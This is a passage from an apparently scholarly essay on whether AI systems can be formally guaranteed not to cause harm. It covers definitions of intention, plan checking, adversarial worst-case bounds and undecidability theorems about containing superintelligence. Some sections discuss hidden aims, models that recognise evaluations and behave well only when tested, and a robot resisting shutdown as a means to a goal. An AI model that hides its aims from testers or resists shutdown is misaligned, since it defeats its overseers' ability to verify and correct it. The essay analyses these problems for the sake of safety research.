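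Ashton's definition of direct intent is less convincing. It requires the agent to have an aim, but lets a court infer that aim if another available action was less likely to cause the result. The owner could have gone shopping, which was less likely to kill the passengers, so on a literal reading he directly intended their deaths, and the distinction between direct and oblique intent disappears. Ashton recognises a related danger in using such a rule to control a machine, since a very safe self-driving car might never leave the garage.

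The choice of variables can also change whether a harm counts as intended. In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the loop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if one variable represents hitting the man and another his death, the agent who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable represents both, the agent intends to kill him. They suggest that the single variable is appropriate when the agent cannot imagine one event without the other. A developer seeking a guarantee could therefore pass a test for intended killing by modelling the impact and the death separately, without changing the system.

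Ward and colleagues correct a different problem, which is that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require an intended outcome to be the best one that the agent considers possible. Suppose that the recommendation program gets its highest reward when a user falls asleep with the app running, although it cannot make her fall asleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends her to "watch" only when she is asleep. Ward and colleagues instead require the agent's choice to make a difference in the particular circumstances, so the program intends her to watch when she is awake and its choice of video keeps her watching. Their definition seems clearly better, because an agent cannot intend to cause something that it believes it cannot influence.

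Their definition also treats necessary steps towards a goal as intended. If a robot has to resist being switched off to fetch coffee, it intends to resist, even though its designer only wanted coffee. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its causal diagram contains a path from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility. A designer can therefore prove that a system does not intend an outcome by showing that no such path exists. This proof does not rule out side effects, however. For example, Alice's car burns even though there is no path from it to Bob's utility.

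Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle unintended harm with a separate measure, the *degree of blameworthiness*. For an action *a*, a bad outcome and an alternative *a′*, it is

*δ × (N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))) / N*

Here δ is how much more likely *a* makes the outcome than *a′* does (zero if it is no more likely), c is the cost of an action to the agent, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less the cost of acting differently reduces the agent's blame. The agent's blameworthiness is the largest value over all the alternatives. Suppose that six people will die if an agent does nothing, and that pulling a lever cannot help five of them but reduces the sixth person's chance of dying to 20 per cent. An agent who does nothing has no blame for the five deaths. For the sixth, his blameworthiness is 0.8 if pulling the lever has no cost to him, and 0.4 if the cost is half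 of N.

The probabilities can differ from the agent's own. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities he would have had after reading them. The measure can therefore cover something like negligence, which a definition of intention leaves out.

### Checking a plan against a principle

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord turned most of the doctrine of double effect into conditions that a theorem prover can check. Their logic has symbols for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. To test whether a harm is a means to a good effect, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the harm, and checks whether it can still derive the good effect. In the trolley cases, it deletes the statements that mention the third person. It can still derive that the other two survive in the switch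 case but not in the push case, so the push fails the test.

They described each case in fewer than 40 formulae, and the test for means took about half a second for the switch and a tenth of that for the push. This shows that a machine can apply the doctrine when it has a complete description of a small world. The program derived the agent's intention from an explicit obligation to save the two people, and it could not represent uncertainty. They call their test for means "far from perfect", and they left out one condition, that the agent would rather avoid the situation, because they found it too difficult to formalise.

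Most systems carry out sequences of actions. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extended moral principles from single actions to the plans that an automatic planner produces. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes this approach as a form of model checking, in which a program evaluates a logical formula over a plan. The 2019 paper's *do-no-harm* principle rejects a plan that causes a bad outcome, while its *do-no-instrumental-harm* principle rejects a plan only if the harm is a means to the goal. In the trolley cases, do-no-harm forbids both the switch and the push, and do-no-instrumental-harm forbids only the push.

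*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) formalizes do-no-harm by making a plan permissible if it causes none of the bad facts that hold in the final state. An injury that heals before the plan ends would not count, a weakness this definition shares with Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) points out that do-no-harm also gives no clear guidance when harm is inevitable.

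The amount of computation needed to check a plan varies widely between principles. A rule that forbids certain kinds of action needs little, because a single pass through the plan will find them. A utilitarian rule, which requires the plan to end in a state at least as good as any other reachable state, needs much more. With 30 independent yes-or-no facts there are about a billion possible states, and finding out whether a better one is reachable is itself a planning problem.

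Checking do-no-harm can also take a lot of computation for a different reason. Suppose the checker tests whether a plan caused a harm by seeing if the harm still occurs when some steps are left out. A robot has a plan of 30 steps, two of which open valves, and either valve is enough to flood a cellar. If the checker leaves out only one of these steps, the cellar still floods, so it finds the cause only when it leaves out both. In the worst case, it has to try every combination of steps, again about a billion. A combination that prevents the harm is quick to confirm once found, but showing that none exists may require a complete search. Do-no-instrumental-harm also requires checking whether the plan would have reached its goal without the harm.

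Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding whether an agent intended an outcome is in general as hard as deciding what caused it, which is intractable. But if the agent cares about at most *k* outcomes, the running time grows only as a polynomial of degree *k* in the size of the problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) concludes from a series of such results that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This conclusion applies to machines that always answer every moral problem correctly, so a checker can still search a short plan completely for a short list of harms.

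### Systems without stable intentions

All the tests for intended harm need information about what the system intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a dog or a person. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine of double effect. An observer who sees only the cars' movements cannot tell them apart. Asking the cars would mean relying on their honesty, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that no one can verify compliance in a system whose inner workings are hidden.

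A more basic objection is that current AI models may have no stable intentions. Ward and colleagues cite the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who warns against applying words such as "believes" and "intends" to language models. They reply that their definition can work without access to the system's internals. An observer changes the environment so that an outcome is guaranteed, then checks whether the system behaves differently. If it does, the outcome was at least part of the reason for its behaviour. For example, one program trained to play a video game ran to the end of each level, where the coin usually was. It kept running when researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, so it had not intended to get the coin.

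This addresses the worry about inner states better than the worry about stability. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their definition in terms of beliefs and utility, but the proof assumes that the system acts optimally under every intervention and changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains from the change. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models fit this description. If a model behaves differently when a user rephrases a request, the test may find an intention under one wording and none under the other. A guarantee that a model never intends harm would have to cover every wording in the class of environments M, including untested ones.

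## Why intended and unintended harm need different specifications and proofs

A developer might be able to guarantee what happens to people without being able to establish what a system intends. Guarantees about outcomes and guarantees about intentions need different specifications. An *outcome-based* specification restricts events in the world, for example "no person is harmed", while an *intention-based* specification restricts the system's reasons for acting, for example "the system never acts in order to harm". A system can satisfy either one while violating the other, even though the outcome-based specification looks stricter because it covers intended, foreseen and accidental harm.

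### Outcomes and reasons

If a valve sticks on the pain-relief pump and the patient dies, the pump has violated the outcome-based specification but not the intention-based one. Ward and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a robotic surgeon operates on a brain tumour patient who has a low chance of surviving the operation and no chance without it. The patient dies. The robot complied with the intention-based specification because it operated to save him. Whether it complied with the outcome-based one depends on the definition of harm. His death would violate a rule against deaths in surgery, but it would not count as harm under a counterfactual definition, since he would have died anyway.

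Suppose a pump's controller has learned to aim at a patient's death. It raises the dose, but a nurse notices and disconnects the pump before the patient is harmed. The controller has therefore satisfied the outcome-based specification. It has still violated the intention-based one because, as Ashton argues, whether an agent intended a result cannot depend on whether it succeeded.

An agent can want a death and cause it without intending to. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not kill his uncle intentionally, because he did not know who the pedestrian was and did not mean to hit anyone. Verifying an intention-based specification therefore requires knowing what the system believes as well as what it wants. A system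 that wrongly believes a lethal dose is harmless could give one without violating the specification.

The outcome-based specification needs no information about beliefs or goals, but it needs a world model because the verifier has to predict how the system's actions will affect people. An intention-based specification may not avoid this demanding requirement in practice.

### Measuring intention in a policy

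Some older AI programs store their beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, and an investigator can read the intentions in the code. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a method for systems that learn their behaviour and contain no such list. Their main example is a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. The method compares the car's *policy*, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, with the policies that would have made the collision most and least likely. The *intention quotient* is

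*ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)*

where P is the probability of a collision under the car's own policy, and P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities under any reasonable policy. The comparison excludes cars that drive absurdly slowly. Suppose that the safest policy would have hit the pedestrian 5 per cent of the time, the most dangerous 85 per cent, and the car's own policy 77 per cent. The quotient is then 0.9, which suggests that the car was steering towards a collision. On an icy road the range might run only from 90 to 95 per cent. The car then had so little influence that its choices are weak evidence of anything.

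The investigator sets two thresholds for the quotient and one for the car's influence. If the result is inconclusive, the program generates variations of the scenario, such as one in which the pedestrian was visible earlier, and averages over them. It may still end with "not enough evidence". That result is acceptable in an investigation, where the method is meant to help assign responsibility after an accident, but a developer can't base a guarantee on it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which restates the method, suggests holding manufacturers to a higher standard if their agents cause harm intentionally.

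The method also requires the car's full policy and a probabilistic model of the road, the car and the pedestrian. With both of these, a verifier could have checked the outcome-based specification directly. A high quotient also shows only that the behaviour is consistent with an intention, not that the agent had it. When Bob burned down his garage for the insurance, setting the fire was the action most likely to destroy Alice's car, so his quotient for destroying it is 1, although he never aimed to. A variation with Alice's car parked down the street would show that it wasn't his target, because he would still burn the garage. But the method uses variations only when the first result is inconclusive, and a quotient of 1 counts as conclusive.

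### Average case and worst case

The kind of harm also determines what a proof about outcomes has to bound. Accidents arise from conditions that nobody arranged to cause harm, so an engineer can describe those conditions with a probability distribution and bound the average:

*Σ P(x) × f(x) ≤ e*

Here x is an input, P(x) is how often it occurs, and f(x) is the probability that the system fails on it. An adversary, an agent that searches for the conditions under which a system fails, does not draw inputs from this distribution. The engineer has to bound the worst case instead:

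*max f(x) ≤ e*

Suppose a program fails on exactly one of a million equally likely inputs, and people use it 10,000 times a day. It will fail once every 100 days on average. If the failure is minor, the developer might accept this. But an adversary who can find the faulty input can trigger the failure at will, which raises the probability of failure per use from the average of one in a million to the worst case of 1.

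Repairs also affect the two quantities differently. If a program has ten faulty inputs and the developer removes nine, accidental failures fall by 90 per cent, but the worst case is unchanged. A good record is also little evidence that a program is safe from attack, since people may start attacking it only after they learn that it has a fault.

Proofs are more valuable in the worst case for the same reason. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) builds on Littlewood's idea that a program might be perfect and that engineers can estimate the probability that it is not. Suppose that a program has a 1 per cent chance of containing any fault, and that a faulty version would fail in one use in 10,000. The probability of an accidental failure in a given use is the product of these two probabilities, one in a million. If an adversary can find any fault that exists, the second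 probability rises to 1 and the risk is 1 per cent. Security against this adversary therefore depends only on the probability that the program contains a fault, which a proof of correctness can reduce.

The physicist Max Tegmark argues in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, that trying to avoid harm is not enough against a superintelligent adversary, and that the adversary should be unable to win. This is right about faults that are the same every time, but stricter than necessary where the system uses randomness. If a door has a random six-digit code and locks permanently after three wrong guesses, an adversary who knows nothing about the code has at most three chances in a million of opening it, however clever they are. The bound holds in the worst case because the adversary cannot influence or observe the random choice.

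### Two safeguards and one adversary

Developers often respond to an imperfect safeguard by adding another. The pump's lockout and flow sensor each fail once in 1,000 treatments, but the bound of one in a million on both failing together holds only if their failures are independent. An adversary can defeat such a bound in two ways.

A saboteur could disable the lockout and the sensor at once by deliberately causing a power surge, even if surges almost never disable both by chance. An engineer who measured how often the two parts fail together in ordinary hospitals would therefore learn little about the risk of sabotage.

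The other way works even if the measured failures are independent. If two filters each miss 1,000 of a million possible inputs, and their misses are independent, about one input will get past both. In ordinary use that input will come up once in a million times, as the multiplication predicts. But an adversary needs only that one input, and can choose it deliberately instead of drawing at random from the distribution over which the failures are independent.

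A third filter of the same quality would reduce the expected number of inputs that all the filters miss to 0.001, so there would probably be none. But systems that accept text have far more than a million possible inputs. With a trillion inputs, about 1,000 would get past all three filters. To protect against an adversary who can search every input, the developer would have to show that none gets past all three. That is a logical claim about every input, and multiplying failure rates can't establish it.

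### Resisting attack and threatening nothing else

Proving that a program resists attack is often easier than proving that it poses no threat to anything else, even though resisting attack means withstanding every possible adversary.

The specification for resisting attack concerns the program itself. For the pump, it might be that no sequence of button presses and network messages makes the software command more than 3.05 milligrams an hour. The proof covers every sequence, so the verifier does not need to predict what an attacker will do or model the attacker's skill or motives. The program and the specification are both finite texts, and the developer can write the program to make the proof easier.

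Suppose the pump also sends a routine status message to other computers in the hospital, and the developer wants to prove that these messages can never cause harm. One of those computers might run an old scheduling program that crashes on an unusual but valid message and loses the record of a patient's allergy. To rule this out, the verifier would need the scheduling program's code, including faults that nobody has discovered, and a model of what the staff do when a record is missing. The verifier would need the same for every other system that might receive the message. The pump would be easy to verify if it sent no messages, but the hospital wants them.

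People are harder to include in a world model than computers. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* discusses a chatbot reply that might contribute to misinformation. The developer cannot know in advance whether somebody will post the reply on social media, put it in a political speech or send it to a stranger, so it is unclear whose minds the model would have to include. A critic of the essay objects that advocates of formal verification had proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is a good objection, because such a guarantee concerns only the machine's output and not everything the DNA might do. But the guarantee covers only the pathogens that somebody has specified.

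### Context that the system never sees

Misuse adds a difficulty that a better world model might not remove, because the evidence that a request is harmful may never reach the system. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline with a link to a malicious page, and the fraudster does not have to show the model that page. They conclude that a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

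Suppose that an honest office worker and a fraudster send the same request, and that the model complies with probability p. It then helps the fraudster with probability p and wrongly refuses the office worker with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to 1 however intelligent the model is. If one such request in 10,000 comes from a fraudster, a model that refuses them all refuses 9,999 honest requests for each fraudulent one.

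Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in bioterrorism and disinformation. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general. Requiring the model to tell the truth does not prevent disinformation, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context himself. They cite research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

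Child sexual abuse material is an exception to their argument, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a specification can forbid the output itself. At first they also listed intimate images made without consent, but they withdrew this example after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person pictured consented. For most misuse they recommend defences outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious addresses. They also think a company can detect malicious accounts afterwards more easily than a model can classify single requests, because an account may have made hundreds of requests and an actual attack is evidence of what the user intended.

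*AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safety measures do belong in the model and that blanket statements either way don't help. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want models to refuse some requests. Their argument is weaker for an AI agent that does the whole job. An agent asked to write the email, build the page behind the link and collect the passwords would have context that a model writing only the email lacks. A guarantee against misuse therefore has to specify what the system S can observe. If S is only the model, a user can leave out the incriminating part. If S includes account records and the agent's other tasks, the verifier has more information to use, though a fraudster could still divide the work between several systems.

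### What behaviour reveals about later choices

An observer who cannot see a system's reasons might try to infer them by watching it for long enough. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind work out how far this can succeed under assumptions that favour the observer. The agent has a consistent causal model of the world and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility in that model. Its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where it was trained. The observer knows what the agent is maximising and has unlimited data from that environment.

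Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, A cures 40 per cent of patients and B cures 60 per cent, so the system prefers B. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that only 40 per cent of the training patients had. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit the training data exactly. In one, B cures 80 per cent of the new patients and A cures 20 per cent, so the system chooses B. In the other, B cures 40 per cent and A cures 80 per cent, so it chooses A. Observing the system in the original environment cannot show which model it has, no matter how much data is collected.

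The gap comes from the other 60 per cent of patients. Among the training patients who already had the new blood pressure, A cured half and B cured all. Nobody has seen what either treatment does to the others once a drug changes their blood pressure, so the system might believe that a given treatment would cure all of them or none. Its estimated cure rate could therefore be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent for A and from 40 to 100 per cent for B. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a choice if and only if the lowest possible value of some alternative exceeds that choice's highest possible value. Here the ranges overlap, so the observer can rule out neither treatment. With the same cure rates, the observer could rule out A if more than two thirds of the training patients had already had the new blood pressure.

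Observing the agent in more environments narrows the ranges. But if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed, and the observer does not know how, the observer cannot rule anything out, whatever the agent did before.

The paper applies the same reasoning to what an agent believes about harm. An observer can put bounds on how much harm the agent expects a decision to do, compared with a default, but usually cannot find the exact amount. For example, the recovery rates in the earlier drug trials fit any harm rate from zero to 20 per cent, and an agent's behaviour in those trials would not show which rate it believed. Fairness is even harder to infer. The paper measures it by whether the agent believes that a person's expected outcome would change if she belonged to another group. Any behaviour is compatible with the belief that it would not, so an observer can never conclude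 from behaviour alone that the agent intends to be unfair, or that it is close to fair.

The results are much weaker if the observer does not know the agent's goal. Suppose the medical AI is pursuing its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90 per cent of the cases that the measure counts as healthy. The bounds on its preferences are then wider but still informative. An observer who suspects a hidden aim, however, cannot assume any connection between the agent's goal and the doctors' measure, so past behaviour places no limit on what the agent will prefer in the new environment.

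These theorems show that a dangerous internal model can fit the data, but not that such a model is likely. They also assume a consistent decision-maker, which current language models may not be. They are still worrying for anyone who wants a guarantee, because even unlimited data from one environment may not determine what the agent will do in another. A real observer is in a worse position, with less data and less knowledge of the agent's goal.

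### A hidden aim

Random testing is a poor way to find a hidden aim, even when the environment does not change. Ten thousand random tests will almost certainly reveal harmful behaviour that occurs on one input in 1,000. But if a system can tell a test from real use and behaves well in every test, no number of tests will reveal any harm it causes in real use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot uniquely identify the underlying aims of a system that recognises evaluation, and concludes that verification needs access to the system's internal workings.

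A proof over all inputs would not have this weakness. It would cover the inputs on which the system would act on its aim, even if no one knew those inputs or the aim. If a verifier has proved that no input leads the pump's controller to deliver more than 3.05 milligrams in an hour, then the controller cannot deliver more within the class M, even if it aims to.

Such a proof would need an exact description of the system, including its learned parameters and every channel through which it can affect anything. It would also need a specification of forbidden outputs or outcomes, because a verifier cannot tell from an output whether the system has a harmful aim. Finally, it would have to cover every possible input. A language model that reads 100 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs, too many to test one by one, so the verifier would have to reason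 about the model's structure.

Even with the proof, the controller could still choose among the permitted doses. A controller that aims at harm could pick a dangerous schedule, however rare such schedules are, just as the controller rewarded for fast pain relief could. The developer would therefore have to show that every schedule within the limit is safe.

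## Theorems about what no checker can decide

Somebody has to find a proof that covers every input. The ideal tool would be a program that reads the code of any AI system and decides whether the system can do harm, but mathematicians showed long ago that nobody can write one. Some researchers infer from this that nobody can guarantee the safety of an advanced AI system, which is a much stronger claim.

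### The halting problem

Some programs stop, such as one that counts down from ten to zero, and others run for ever, such as one that counts upwards with no limit. It can be hard to tell which kind a program is. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742, is false. Running the program may not show whether it ever stops, because after running for a year it could still stop the next day.

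The *halting problem* is to write a single program that decides, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. Suppose such a program, H, exists. It can then be used to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P as its input. D runs H to check whether P would stop if P received its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D goes into an endless loop, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore loops if H outputs that D will stop, and stops if H outputs that D will loop. H is wrong either way, so it does not solve the halting problem.

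A question about programs is *decidable* if some program finishes with the correct answer in every case, and *undecidable* otherwise. Undecidability applies to questions about infinite collections of cases, and such a question can still be answered for particular programs. For example, a program that counts down from ten will clearly stop.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result on halting by proving that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a checker can decide whether a program's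 description has at most 100 states by counting them.

The proof reduces the halting problem to a question about behaviour. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program that controls a drug pump, whether the program ever commands a lethal dose. To find out whether a program P stops on an input I, a programmer could write a new program that runs P on I and then commands a lethal dose. The new program commands the dose if and only if P stops on I, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The checker therefore cannot exist. The same construction works for any other non-trivial semantic property, with a suitable behaviour in place of the lethal dose.

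### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this argument to a machine far more intelligent than any human. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether a program R will harm humans when it runs on an input D, which may be as complex as the state of the world. A second function, Control(R, D), allows R to run on D if and only if Harm finds no danger. They then construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I and has two steps:

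*run T on I, then run HarmHumans()*

HarmHumans() is a routine that harms people and takes a finite time. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops on I, because only then does it reach its second step. A correct Harm function could therefore determine whether T stops on I, for every T and I. No program can do that, so no program can compute Harm for every R and D, and therefore none can compute Control.

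The proof is valid. The conclusion that nobody can contain a superintelligence needs further premises, and some of them are doubtful.

One premise, a reasonable idealisation, is that running T is harmless because an abstract computation has no contact with the outside world. A program stuck running T can do harm if it controls a ventilator, but then a programmer could reverse the construction so that the program does harm only if T never stops.

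Another premise is that the machine can take some harmful action. An AI agent with access to the internet and a bank account surely can. But if the hardware makes a forbidden action impossible, every program satisfies the specification, so the property is trivial and Rice's theorem does not apply. For example, if a mechanical governor prevents the pump's motor from moving more than 0.305 millilitres of fluid an hour, no software can exceed that limit, and the verifier does not need to read the software.

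Alfonseca and colleagues also state that a harm checker must simulate the program in isolation. Their proof does not use this claim, which is false in general. If a program contains no instruction for sending messages and cannot acquire one, a checker can establish, without running the program, that it will send none.

A more important premise is that a superintelligent machine can run any program. Alfonseca and colleagues need this premise because the theorem is about all programs, and a superintelligence is only one. If a machine runs any code that its input contains, predicting what it will do on every input is as hard as predicting what every program will do. An AI agent that writes and executes code resembles such a machine. But if the machine runs all such code in a secure compartment with no access to harmful actions, the developer can prove that the code is harmless without knowing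 what any of it does.

The argument also depends on an unusual definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A guard that blocks every harmful action and a few harmless ones would not count as containing the machine, although in ordinary English it would. The theorem therefore rules out a guard that blocks all harmful actions and no harmless ones, but not a more cautious guard. This distinction was easy to miss in publicity such as the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

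### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

Soon after the paper came out, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which argues that engineers need to verify only the programs they intend to use, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers can also write a program to be easier to verify, and they have verified an operating system. The original paper assumes that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER replies that its designers could build it not to run arbitrary subroutines, and that it does not need to run them to solve the problems people care about.

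Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that it cannot work for a superintelligence, which would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. Programmers already write verified software in general-purpose languages, so the language is not a serious obstacle. Handling the state of the world is, but the difficulty is building an accurate world model, which has little to do with computability theory.

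Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of prediction with an example that also supports CSER. A *busy beaver* is a simple abstract machine that stops after writing the most symbols possible for a machine with its number of internal states. No program can decide in general whether a machine is a busy beaver. When the paper came out, the best five-state machine known wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and nobody knew whether another could beat it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that none can, and a computer checked the proof. The general problem is still undecidable, but people settled this case by studying the remaining machines one by one.

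CSER's reply shows that a guarantee is possible in principle, but not that anyone can provide one for current AI models. Programmers wrote the verified operating system with a proof in mind, whereas training sets a language model's parameters, and nobody chooses them to make verification easier. CSER also concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences that are very hard to predict in practice.

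### What a checker can give up

No checker can be sound, complete and guaranteed to finish on every program. A developer can give up any one of the three, but giving up the guarantee of finishing helps less than it appears to.

The other two properties are easy to achieve without soundness. A checker could run each program for a million steps and approve the program if it does no harm in that time. This checker always finishes and approves every safe program, but it also approves a program that first does harm at step 1,000,001.

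If a checker need not be complete, it can approve only the programs it proves safe before a deadline and reject the rest. Every approval is then correct. If the checker rejects a safe program, the developer can simplify it or supply a proof. A program can check any finished proof step by step in finite time, although no program can find a proof for every safe program. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that any practical checker will have a small but positive error rate, but all its errors can be rejections of safe programs.

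A checker that need not finish could run a program indefinitely and reject it if it ever does harm. It would eventually catch every harmful program and never reject a safe one, but it would also never approve a safe program that runs for ever. Even with unlimited time, no checker can approve every safe program and no others. If one could, somebody could run it on HaltHarm while simulating HaltHarm on another computer. Either the checker would eventually approve HaltHarm, which would show that T never stops, or the simulation would eventually reach the harmful step, which would show that T does stop.

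A checker meant to guarantee against harm should give up completeness. How much this matters depends on which safe systems it rejects. If it rejected every system capable enough to be useful, the practical outcome would be close to what Alfonseca and colleagues claim. Their theorem shows only that any sound checker that always finishes will reject some safe programs, so it leaves open whether those include all the useful ones.

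### Machines that always halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose to avoid undecidability by building only systems that are certain to stop. A basic neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations for each input, so it always stops. If its input has L bits, a program could in principle check its output for all 2ᴸ possible inputs. Melo and colleagues also suggest assembling larger systems from parts and operations already proved safe.

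A system built from parts that always finish may still run forever if it repeats them in a loop. A language model might produce text endlessly, so developers impose a maximum length. An AI agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which could also run forever. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. For a pump that has to run for 72 hours, a developer could instead require each control cycle to finish and limit the number of cycles. At ten cycles a second, the limit would be 2,592,000.

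Every real computer has a finite memory, so its behaviour is decidable in principle even without a counter. A computer with *m* bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself for ever. But one million bits give 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, far too many to search. Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for about 2⁸⁰ steps, which they regard as tractable. This is optimistic, because a computer that checked a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years.

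Melo and colleagues' most practical suggestion is a filter. A *judge function* checks each output, and the system replaces any output that fails with a substitute known to pass. Proving that every output satisfies the judge is then almost immediate, so all the difficulty lies in defining the judge. The pump's judge can add up the doses of the past hour, but a language model's judge would need a definition of harmful text that also covers harmful tasks divided into harmless steps. They acknowledge that a system that always stops is not necessarily safe, and that checking it may still take too long.

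### Newer theorems and their definitions

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 claim stronger impossibility results, but few have been peer reviewed. Alfonseca and colleagues' paper appeared in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and a version of Melo and colleagues' paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. The AAAI 2026 conference accepted *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) for its AI alignment track, but that paper is about how hard it is for humans and AI systems to reach agreement, not about undecidability. The other papers discussed below are preprints that list no journal or conference. Their conclusions depend heavily on their definitions.

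Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They call a system *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". A system is *trusted* if people assume it is safe, and *generally intelligent* if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

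In the simplest version of their proof, a system A determines whether programs always stop. A programmer writes a program G that runs A on G's own text. If A answers that G always stops, G loops forever; otherwise, G stops. If A is safe, it cannot answer that G stops, because that answer would be false. It must give some other answer, and G then stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can therefore prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer. Adding a rule to A to handle G would not help, because the new system would have its own version of G.

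This definition of safety has little to do with harm. A system that gives a poisoner accurate instructions is safe under it, while one that makes a harmless mistake about geography is not. The definition of general intelligence is very demanding, since failing one self-referential puzzle disqualifies a system that solves every other problem. A human would do no better if the puzzle were about a program that loops whenever she declares that it stops. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that humans are strictly superior, and they accept that a safe, trusted system could solve a vast number of interesting problems.

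The theorem does matter for an AI system used as a verifier. If the verifier is sound and people rely on its soundness, they can prove some programs safe that it cannot. Restricting the verifier to finite problems does not remove this difficulty. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it will not stop within T steps, but a safe system must answer "don't know" about it unless the system itself runs for almost T steps. They also consider a system that gives probabilities, and call it safe if these are within 0.25 of the true values. If such a system always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but the system never gives an answer about it.

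In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) replaces certainty of finishing with *tractability*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the system. Agarwal concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable over an unlimited range of inputs. Part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, but Agarwal concedes that the theorem doesn't apply to current language models, because they read a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. For them, the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to verify a large but finite network.

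Agarwal also argues that a tractable verifier can test only finitely many inputs, so it cannot distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one that behaves the same way on those inputs. The paper's example is a system that outputs 1 if a number *x* between 0 and 1 is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only when *x* is greater than 0.04 and at most 0.06, so a verifier that tests no input in that range cannot tell them apart.

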